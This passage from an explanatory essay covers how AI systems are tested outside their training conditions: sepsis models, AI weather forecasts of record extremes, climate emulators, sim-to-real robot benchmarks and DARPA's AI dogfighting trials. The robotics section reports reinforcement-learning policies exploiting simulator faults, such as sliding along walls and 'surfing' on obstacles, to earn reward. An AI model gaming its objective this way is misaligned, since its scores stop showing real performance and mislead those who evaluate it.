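Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model on their own patients, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. One way to do this is a silent trial like Dutta and colleagues', in which a hospital trains the model on its past records, runs it on current patients without showing clinicians the predictions, and chooses a threshold from the results. Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each week of the trial to check whether performance drifted, and found no change in nearly six months.

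Running the model silently prevents its alerts from influencing the records used to test it. If staff can see an alert, it may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count as evidence of a suspected infection under Sepsis-3. If the patient also has signs of organ dysfunction, a false alarm can then be recorded as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested a model already in use and acknowledge that this could have inflated its measured accuracy. They found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

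Accurate predictions also do not prove that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts based on Epic's model began. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases. This would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

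## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasters regularly have to predict values that nobody has ever measured in a given place, and more often as the climate warms. A hospital that adopts a sepsis model is in this position less often, because it mostly treats kinds of patients that other hospitals have already recorded.

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It uses equations for motion, mass and energy to calculate how the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of interest. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a box. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is a leading model of this kind. Its equations still apply when the temperature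 exceeds the local record.

GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University contain no such equations. Each uses neural networks $M_\theta$ to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state $x(t)$,

$$\hat x(t+\Delta t)=M_\theta(x(t)),$$

and reaches later times by repeating the step on its own output. The developers fitted the parameters $\theta$ to ERA5, ECMWF's *reanalysis*. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather in which a single physics-based model, repeatedly corrected with observations from the time, supplies values for every point on a global grid. The three systems learned from the years 1979 to 2017, and one version of GraphCast from two further years.

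### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared these systems with HRES on weather outside the range of the training data. For grid cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, the heat record is

$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\,\in\,1979\text{–}2017,\;t\,\in\,m}x_{s,t},$$

and any later value above it counts as record-breaking. Cold records use the minimum, and wind records the maximum wind speed. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not separate events, because a single heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells and at several times.

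The main measure is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller errors than HRES for temperature two metres above the ground at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly every lead time. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost all lead times. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. Results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

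The AI models generally forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather exceeded the record. They also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, with a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES performed better. The preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), described HRES's error as nearly constant for both heat and cold records. The journal version limits this to cold records and reports that HRES mildly underestimates heat.

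### The forecaster's dilemma

These comparisons use only cases where the weather turned out to be extreme. Choosing cases by their outcome favours a model that forecasts extremes too often, because most of its false alarms fall on days that the comparison leaves out. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

It can also make a perfect forecast look capped. Suppose the temperature differs from the seasonal average by $y=m+e$, where $m$ is the part that anyone could know two days ahead and $e$ is unpredictable. Let both be normally distributed around zero, with variances of 22.5 and 2.5. The forecast with the smallest squared error is $m$. Among days with a given outcome $y$, its average is

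$$E[m\mid y]=\frac{22.5}{22.5+2.5}\,y=0.9y.$$

The forecast is too low by 1.2 degrees on days 12 degrees above average, and by 1.5 degrees on days 15 degrees above average. This shortfall grows linearly with the departure from average, even though no better forecast exists. Adding 1.3 degrees to every forecast would make the forecasts look almost unbiased on those hot days, but it would raise the root mean square error over all days from 1.6 to 2.0 degrees.

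*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the claim of a structural limit. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, so we should expect growing underprediction whether or not the model can extrapolate.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the dilemma affected their results. They reported errors on all days, and no model seemed to have done well on records by exaggerating extremes. They also compared precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. HRES had the better combination. They then selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping those where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors, but this check had far fewer cases and covered only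 those two models.

The dilemma does not explain why HRES looked so much less biased. If HRES were a random draw from the same range of possible outcomes, $m+e'$ with $e'$ independent of $e$, its average on days with outcome $y$ would also be $0.9y$, with more scatter. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) attribute its smaller bias to a single physical simulation not shrinking towards the average. They found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's *ensemble*, 50 simulations from slightly different starting conditions, in more than 80% of heat records in 2022. A random draw would be warmer about half the time, so HRES must differ from the ensemble in some way besides being a single simulation, perhaps in its finer grid.

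### Two versions of the truth

Some of the gap may come from the choice of reference data. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against its own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast, known as HRES-fc0. The two references disagree widely about extremes. These are the numbers of values in 2020 that exceeded the ERA5 records for 1979–2017:

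| Record | According to ERA5 | According to HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 |

The main comparison scored the AI models against the same ERA5 values that had qualified as records. It scored HRES against HRES-fc0, which was slightly less extreme for heat and cold in those cases, so the AI models were at a disadvantage. HRES had a disadvantage too, because the AI models started from ERA5, whose starting conditions at midnight and noon use observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three for HRES.

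Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same reference. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on ERA5's heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES was best when the reference was HRES-fc0. The evidence that the AI models are weaker at forecasting wind is firmer, because HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records against either reference. But in cases where both the AI models and HRES had forecast a wind record, the AI models did better against ERA5.

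The original study also evaluated operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better. But GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which included the records from the test year, 2020. Extrapolation alone therefore cannot explain that version's errors on those records.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

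A more direct way to test extrapolation is to remove extremes from the training data and leave the rest unchanged. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

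The researchers trained five copies of the network on each of three datasets. The first was ERA5 for 1979 to 2015. The second excluded the moments when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms, and a quarter of the data overall. The third was a control of the same size as the second, which excluded a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. The researchers tested every copy on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, about Category 5.

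The networks trained on the full and control sets forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the network trained without strong storms, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and pressure barely fell below 980. If a storm was already stronger than any in the training set when the forecast began, this network predicted that it would weaken. It greatly underestimated Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Its forecasts for Lee stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all forecasts from the other two networks fell below 970. Its scores on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones did not reveal the problem, since they were about the same as those of the other networks.

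The examples missing from training caused these differences. The forecaster's dilemma cannot explain them, because all the networks had the same training objective and were tested on the same storms.

Training on strong cyclones from one ocean partly made up for leaving out those from another. Two more training sets each left out strong cyclones in just one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Networks trained on these sets predicted that the test storms in that basin would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the network trained on all the data.

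The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. A pressure of 970 hPa was therefore within the range of the training data, but not for tropical cyclones.

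Sun and colleagues also asked whether the network was missing a physical law. Above the surface layer, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the training data had included strong storms. The network trained on everything was no more consistent with physics, yet it forecast the storms far better, so enforcing the balance might not make up for missing examples.

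The rainfall in Dubai in 2024 was also unprecedented there, and GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can do this when a new event has similar dynamics to past extremes in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of the Dubai rain, calls this translocation. It makes local records a less reliable test of whether conditions are new to a model. A temperature of 40 °C is exceptional in London but ordinary in Baghdad, and the training data of a global model include Baghdad. An unfamiliar state of the atmosphere also need not break any record, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out.

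### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI systems produce ensembles, like ECMWF's, instead of a single average forecast. An ensemble can give a reasonable probability of a new record even when its average is below the existing one. Zhang and colleagues expected such systems to do poorly on records too, because they learn from the same history.

To test this without falling into the forecaster's dilemma, Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every case, record or not, by

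$$\int_u^\infty\big[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\big]^2dz,$$

where $u$ is a threshold fixed in advance, $x$ is the outcome and $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$. Lower is better. Suppose a value one degree above the record occurs 20% of the time, and otherwise there is no record. A forecaster who gives it a 20% probability has an average score of 0.16. One who always rules it out scores 0.20, and one who always predicts it scores 0.80.

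One study compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's over land in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021 and ERA5 as the reference. Two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored 29% worse two days ahead.

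For heat, the advantage grew to between 55% and 62% when the threshold was two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. But the AI systems gained this advantage by giving less probability to extreme heat that did not occur. Only 28 cases in the whole year were that hot, and on those, three of the four systems scored worse than ECMWF's ensemble. The ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it appeared in ERA5, possibly because its model's climate differs from ERA5's. The results for cold are stronger evidence that AI forecasts can go beyond local records, because all four systems did better than the ensemble on the 203 cases where equally extreme cold occurred.

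Wessel and colleagues studied heat in 2022 on a finer grid, with HRES-fc0 as the main reference. They tested two operational systems, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast called WeatherGen. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded every ECMWF member even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead, while the AI systems gave substantial probability to values near it.

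The physics-based ensemble's forecasts covered too narrow a range, especially on the warm side. A standard statistical correction based on its 2018 and 2019 forecasts cut its share of missed records to 9–16%. The AI systems still had better Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). For records three days ahead, the AI systems improved on the uncorrected ensemble's score by 24% and 21%, and the corrected ensemble improved on it by 14%.

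Here, too, the results depended on the reference dataset. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI systems lost most of their lead and did worse than ECMWF's ensemble on some scores. Wessel and colleagues therefore used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. Both reference datasets also draw on these readings, but the AI systems did not learn from them directly. For records set at the stations, the AI systems' Brier scores were 7% to 19% better than the ensemble's, depending on the system and the lead time.

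WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so values beyond the 1979–2017 record were not always outside its training range. GenCast-mini is a stricter test because its training data end in 2018. At every lead time, it forecast record heat and cold better than ECMWF's ensemble did, and record wind worse. The prediction that AI ensembles would forecast record heat worse than physics-based models has not held up so far, although Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

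### Cyclone strength, simulated storms and hybrids

Tropical cyclones remain harder to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. But its peak winds were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, whereas ECMWF's were on average within 10% of the reference. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, so its path is easier to learn than its strength.

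Part of the weakness comes from the training data. ERA5 understates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would understate them too. WeatherNext Cyclones, an operational system described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. This result is an average over storms, so it does not establish how accurate the system would be for a storm stronger than any in its database.

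Simulated storms could extend the training range. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model that lets a computer calculate which changes to the starting conditions push a forecast towards a chosen outcome. Small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona of 2022 produced a storm that turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal propose such storms as training data, but this leaves open whether a network trained on them would forecast real ones better.

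*3DTCR* (2026) trained a model on simulations of western Pacific cyclones and used it to add detail to FuXi's forecasts. The model produced stronger winds than FuXi had for a storm in the eastern Pacific and one in the Atlantic. There were no comparable detailed simulations of those two storms, so nobody could measure the accuracy of the added detail.

Hybrid models keep the equations for large-scale motion and learn the rest. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues named the best-known hybrid, Google's NeuralGCM, as a promising direction. The journal version still recommends hybrids but no longer mentions NeuralGCM. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that hybrids can forecast unseen storms before they have been tested as rigorously as FourCastNet was.

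### Emulating a changed climate

Climate researchers use *emulators*, learned models that replace all or part of a slow climate simulation and run for decades instead of days. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that such models always have to predict out of distribution, since they learn from the present climate to project a different one. To measure the change so far, they compared ERA5 data for 1979–1988 with four later periods, using the energy distance

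$$2E\|X-Y\|-E\|X-X'\|-E\|Y-Y'\|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random draws from the early period, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from a later one. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The evidence of a shift in temperature, rainfall, moisture and pressure patterns grew stronger with each later period.

Nobody can test an emulator on the weather of 2080, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose testing it on a warmer season than the one it was trained on. They checked this approach with up to 200 small neural networks of different designs that predict monthly rainfall. They trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs with smaller errors in the seasonal test also had smaller errors in the test across decades.

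They treat the seasons as covariate shift because the laws of physics are the same in January and July. That holds for the complete atmosphere, but these networks predict rainfall from only three variables, and anything left out could change how those variables relate to rainfall. A future summer may also be hotter than any on record, and splitting past data by season cannot reproduce that. The test is therefore more useful for finding fragile emulators than for confirming that an emulator is robust.

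Current hybrid emulators performed significantly worse under seasonal shifts. Dividing an emulator into physically meaningful parts, so that it can combine familiar components in new ways, substantially improved its predictions in unfamiliar conditions but made them modestly worse in familiar ones.

Researchers also hope to run fast emulators for very long periods to estimate how often the rarest storms occur. Sun and colleagues doubt that this will work for storms stronger than those in the training data. If an emulator has the same limit as FourCastNet, a longer run will produce more storms of the kinds it learned from but no reliable estimate of how often stronger ones occur.

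## Simulated trials and real performance: household robots and air combat

Developers of robots, driverless cars and combat aircraft use simulated trials, which are cheaper, faster and safer than real ones. Roboticists can check their simulations sooner than climate researchers can, because they can run a trial in a simulator and repeat it in a real room the same afternoon. Several teams have measured how well robots' results in simulation predict their results in real trials.

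### The same room, real and simulated

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied a basic household skill, reaching a given spot in an unfamiliar room. The robot follows a *policy*, a learned rule that chooses each action from what the sensors detect. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal in at most 200 steps.

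The team set up three layouts of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned each with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. They then ran nine policies, all trained in simulation on other buildings, three times each over the same 15 routes in the room and in its replica. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

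If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ on the robot, and the averages over all policies are $\bar s$ and $\bar r$, the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC) is

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

This is Pearson's correlation coefficient. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, and is near 0 if higher scores in simulation do not tend to go with either higher or lower scores in reality.

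Kadian and colleagues first used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public contest held entirely in simulation. Under those settings, the SRCC for success rates was 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The team also used a path score, which is 0 for a failed run and otherwise the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Its SRCC was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulator and robot, so the contest might have had a different winner on real robots.

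One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes steering smoother for human players. The policies had learned to press against obstacles and slip round them, which fails on a real robot because its bump sensors stop it on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall, so some routes came out shorter than the shortest possible one.

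The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and leaving out the random error gave the best predictions. The SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. The contest settings had no random error either, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. These are the path scores of four of the policies:

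| Policy | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour, trained with sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour camera, trained without sliding | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The improved figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the settings using the same nine policies on which it reports the SRCC. This bias is limited, since only one setting changed and there was a physical reason to change it. But with only nine policies, the usual 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, even without accounting for the choice of settings.

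Higher scores on a simulated benchmark can also go with worse real performance. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real performance on four tasks for a robot arm and a robot hand. Scores on CortexBench, an existing set of simulated tasks, had a correlation (SRCC) of −0.475 with real performance. In simulations built to match the real conditions, the SRCC was 0.895.

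### Why training finds the simulator's errors

Let $R(\pi)$ be the real score of policy $\pi$ and $S(\pi)=R(\pi)+e(\pi)$ its simulated score, where $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Suppose $\hat\pi$ has the highest simulated score and $\pi^*$ the highest real score. Since $S(\hat\pi)\ge S(\pi^*)$,

$$e(\hat\pi)-e(\pi^*)\;\ge\;R(\pi^*)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;0.$$

The error therefore favours the policy that wins in the simulator, $\hat\pi$, at least as much as the one that performs best in reality. The inequality also implies that $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy's real performance by at most the difference between the two errors, so nothing is lost if the error is the same for every policy.

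Training makes the problem worse because it is a long search for high values of $S$. Kadian and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward. Reward counts the same whether the policy earns it by sliding round a corner or by steering round it. A misleading background appears at a fixed rate in a fixed collection of photographs, but a policy in training generates its own experience, so it will return to a fault in the simulator for as long as doing so earns reward.

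Kadian and colleagues mention two other cases. In one, researchers tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and got tall ones that fell over and somersaulted instead. In the other, agents that OpenAI had trained to play hide-and-seek exploited the physics to "surf" on top of obstacles.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but the results they report are milder. The three policies trained with sliding averaged a path score of 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. The two groups also trained with different amounts of random movement error, so the difference in scores does not show that sliding helped. The scores do suggest that, in this room, sliding reduced the accuracy of the simulated test more than it reduced the robots' performance.

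### Level, ranking and appearance

A simulator can be wrong about success rates and still be useful for choosing between policies, as long as its error is the same for every policy. Suppose a company has three policies for loading a dishwasher and two simulators to test them in. In the first simulator, plates slip from the gripper more often than they would in reality, whichever policy is used. The second leaves out shadows, which policy A uses to judge distance.

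| Policy | Real success (%) | Slippery simulator (%) | Shadowless simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Both simulators understate real success by 20 points on average. The slippery one ranks the policies correctly, with an SRCC of 1. The shadowless one has an SRCC of 0.5 and ranks B first, so a company that used it to choose a policy would lose 20 points of real success. But both simulators would mislead a company that wanted to know whether policy A was good enough to sell.

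Realistic images do not show that a simulator can be trusted. Habitat's replica of the room came from a detailed scan, but the scan did not determine how the simulator handled collisions. The simulator's predictions were best without added random movement error, even though real motors are imprecise. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error did not match the robot's actual behaviour. Appearance still matters to a policy that steers by camera. When the researchers removed 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces, the SRCC fell by 23%.

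### Robot arms in SIMPLER

Researchers usually train robot-arm policies on recordings of real robots, so they need a simulator only for testing. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER. They aimed to preserve the differences in performance between policies, not to reproduce real success rates exactly.

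To make the simulated arm move like the real one, the researchers replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until it followed the recorded path. To make the scene look right, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied colours and textures from real images.

They considered Pearson's correlation insufficient on its own. If all the policies have similar real success rates, a little noise can change it greatly, and it penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but not along a straight line. An ordinary rank correlation solves the second problem but treats a swap between near-equals as seriously as a swap between a good policy and a bad one. They therefore added the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For $N$ policies with real scores $R_i$ and simulated scores $S_i$,

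$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The MMRV takes the largest real difference between each policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the policies. In the dishwasher example, the shadowless simulator swaps A and B, which are 20 points apart. A and B each contribute 0.2 and C contributes 0, so the MMRV is 0.13. For the slippery simulator, it is 0.

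Li, Hsu and colleagues compared three ways of ranking six policies that pick up a drink can, move one object near another, and open and close drawers.

| Method of ranking | Pearson correlation with real success | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recorded actions | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER with randomly varied appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER matched to the real scene | 0.924 | 0.056 |

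The held-out error was the worst guide to real performance. It measures how closely a policy imitates the recorded action in a recorded situation. When the policy controls a robot, each action changes the next camera image, so a small mistake can lead to situations that are not in the recordings.

Matching only part of the simulation's appearance to the real scene could make its predictions worse. For three policies on the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 when the researchers matched the background and the drawers but not the robot arm, and fell to 0.050 when they matched all three. They suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the image disrupt the policies.

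The team also tested one of SIMPLER's predictions on a real robot. In simulation, the success rate of a policy called Octo-Base ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the colouring of the robot's arm, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance dropped more than RT-1-X's. This is stronger evidence than a correlation computed from existing results.

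SIMPLER was not reliable for every policy. *AutoEval* (2025) found that a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting a toy eggplant in a sink, but often succeeded on the real robot. This is the same situation as policy A's in the shadowless simulator. *AutoEval* instead automates trials on real robots, which cut the time people spent on them by more than 99%.

### RoboArena and PolaRiS

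Real trials are the standard for judging any simulator, but they usually cover only a few tasks in a few rooms. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads them across seven universities that own the same kind of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs two policies without knowing which policies they are, and records which did better. A statistical model then ranks the policies from these preferences, allowing for differences in task difficulty.

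The study made 612 such comparisons between seven policies. After each one, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, making 4,284 runs in all, and used the average scores as the reference ranking, treated as the true one. RoboArena's comparisons came closer to this ranking than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. RoboArena had some advantage, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks as its comparisons and included the same runs. The result still supports testing robots in varied conditions if they are meant to work in many places.

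*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returned to simulation with better copies of real scenes. A user films a room for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D scene that a physics simulator can use. The whole process usually takes less than an hour. Unlike SIMPLER, PolaRiS can simulate the view from a camera on the robot's moving wrist, which most recent policies need.

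The team built copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its copy. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.9 on average and 0.81 in the worst scene. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's. On Libero, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all the same policies succeeded 90–95% of the time, although some did well on real robots and others did poorly. Libero's scores, like the near-perfect ones in the Habitat Challenge, were too high to tell policies apart.

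Even with realistic scenes, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately without further training. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy briefly on a mixture of real data and about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. This accustomed the policies to simulated images, though too much of this training made the predictions worse. The policy in the simulator also now differs slightly from the one that runs on the robot, so the method assumes that the extra training does not favour some policies over others.

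Jain and colleagues combined the simulator with the real robot to find out what the simulator was getting wrong. A policy did as well as before when it saw real images and the arm followed simulated movements, but its performance fell by about 25% when the images were simulated and the movements were real. In Kadian and colleagues' experiment, the errors that mattered were in the physics instead, so the important errors depend on the task. The PolaRiS tasks involve rigid objects. Jain and colleagues caution that soft materials and complicated contact remain hard to simulate, and they do not propose replacing real trials with PolaRiS.

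### Simulated tests in 2026

Recent work still uses these measures. *SimFoundry* (2026), which automates the building of simulated scenes, reports Pearson's correlation and MMRV, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds a rank correlation. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir and colleagues (2026) change the textures and positions of objects in simulated scenes to see which policies stop working.

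NVIDIA reports that policies rank in its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, much as they do in RoboArena. Success rates in RoboLab are low, which leaves more room to distinguish policies than Libero's 90–95%. In one set of 420 trials, π0-FAST succeeded in 23.3% and the related policy π0 in 6.4%.

Comparisons often include very few policies. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, has only four methods per task. Correlations based on four points are unstable, so the benchmark pools all 16 combinations of method and task. But pooling can inflate the correlation when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose method X really succeeds 85% of the time on an easy task and 25% on a hard one, while method Y succeeds 75% and 15% of the time. A simulator that swaps the two methods' figures ranks them wrongly on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.95. Pooling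 X-rays from two hospitals inflated a score in a similar way. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV, which would expose the swap because it is calculated within each task.

Even tests on real robots become less reliable once people compete on them. Atreya and colleagues warned that developers might optimise for RoboArena's ranking. A blog post by itcanthink, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete their assigned comparisons. The leaderboard now marks policies scored on few trials.

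### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

In August 2020 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one combat at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the teams, describes entries ranging from hand-written rules to systems that learned everything. The winner, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator and won five to nil.

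The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position and motion at every moment. In an aircraft, a pilot or computer has to estimate these from eyesight and imperfect sensors, and can lose track of the opponent. The agents therefore trained with information they would partly lose in a real aircraft, unlike the parcel firm's model, which lacked a variable that mattered.

The two sides had also learned to fight in different places, the agent in the simulator and the pilot in real aircraft, where a reckless manoeuvre can kill. The contest therefore tested the pilot out of distribution, but not the agent. The score is good evidence that the agent had mastered simulated dogfights, but weak evidence of how it would perform in real ones.

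DARPA held the trials to reduce the risks of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), and did not present them as proof of readiness for combat. ACE aimed to build trust in autonomous aircraft and end in live flights. It started with dogfights because human pilots must master basic manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions, such as attacking air defences.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the live flights began in early December 2022. Developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the aircraft flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an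 hour.

Two pilots stayed in the X-62A's cockpit in case they needed to take over. A safety trip system also disengages the experimental software when the aircraft exceeds set limits. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says this system lets teams revise an agent and fly it again within hours. The official also says that flying agents trained in simulation is critical for checking how live flight differs from the simulator.

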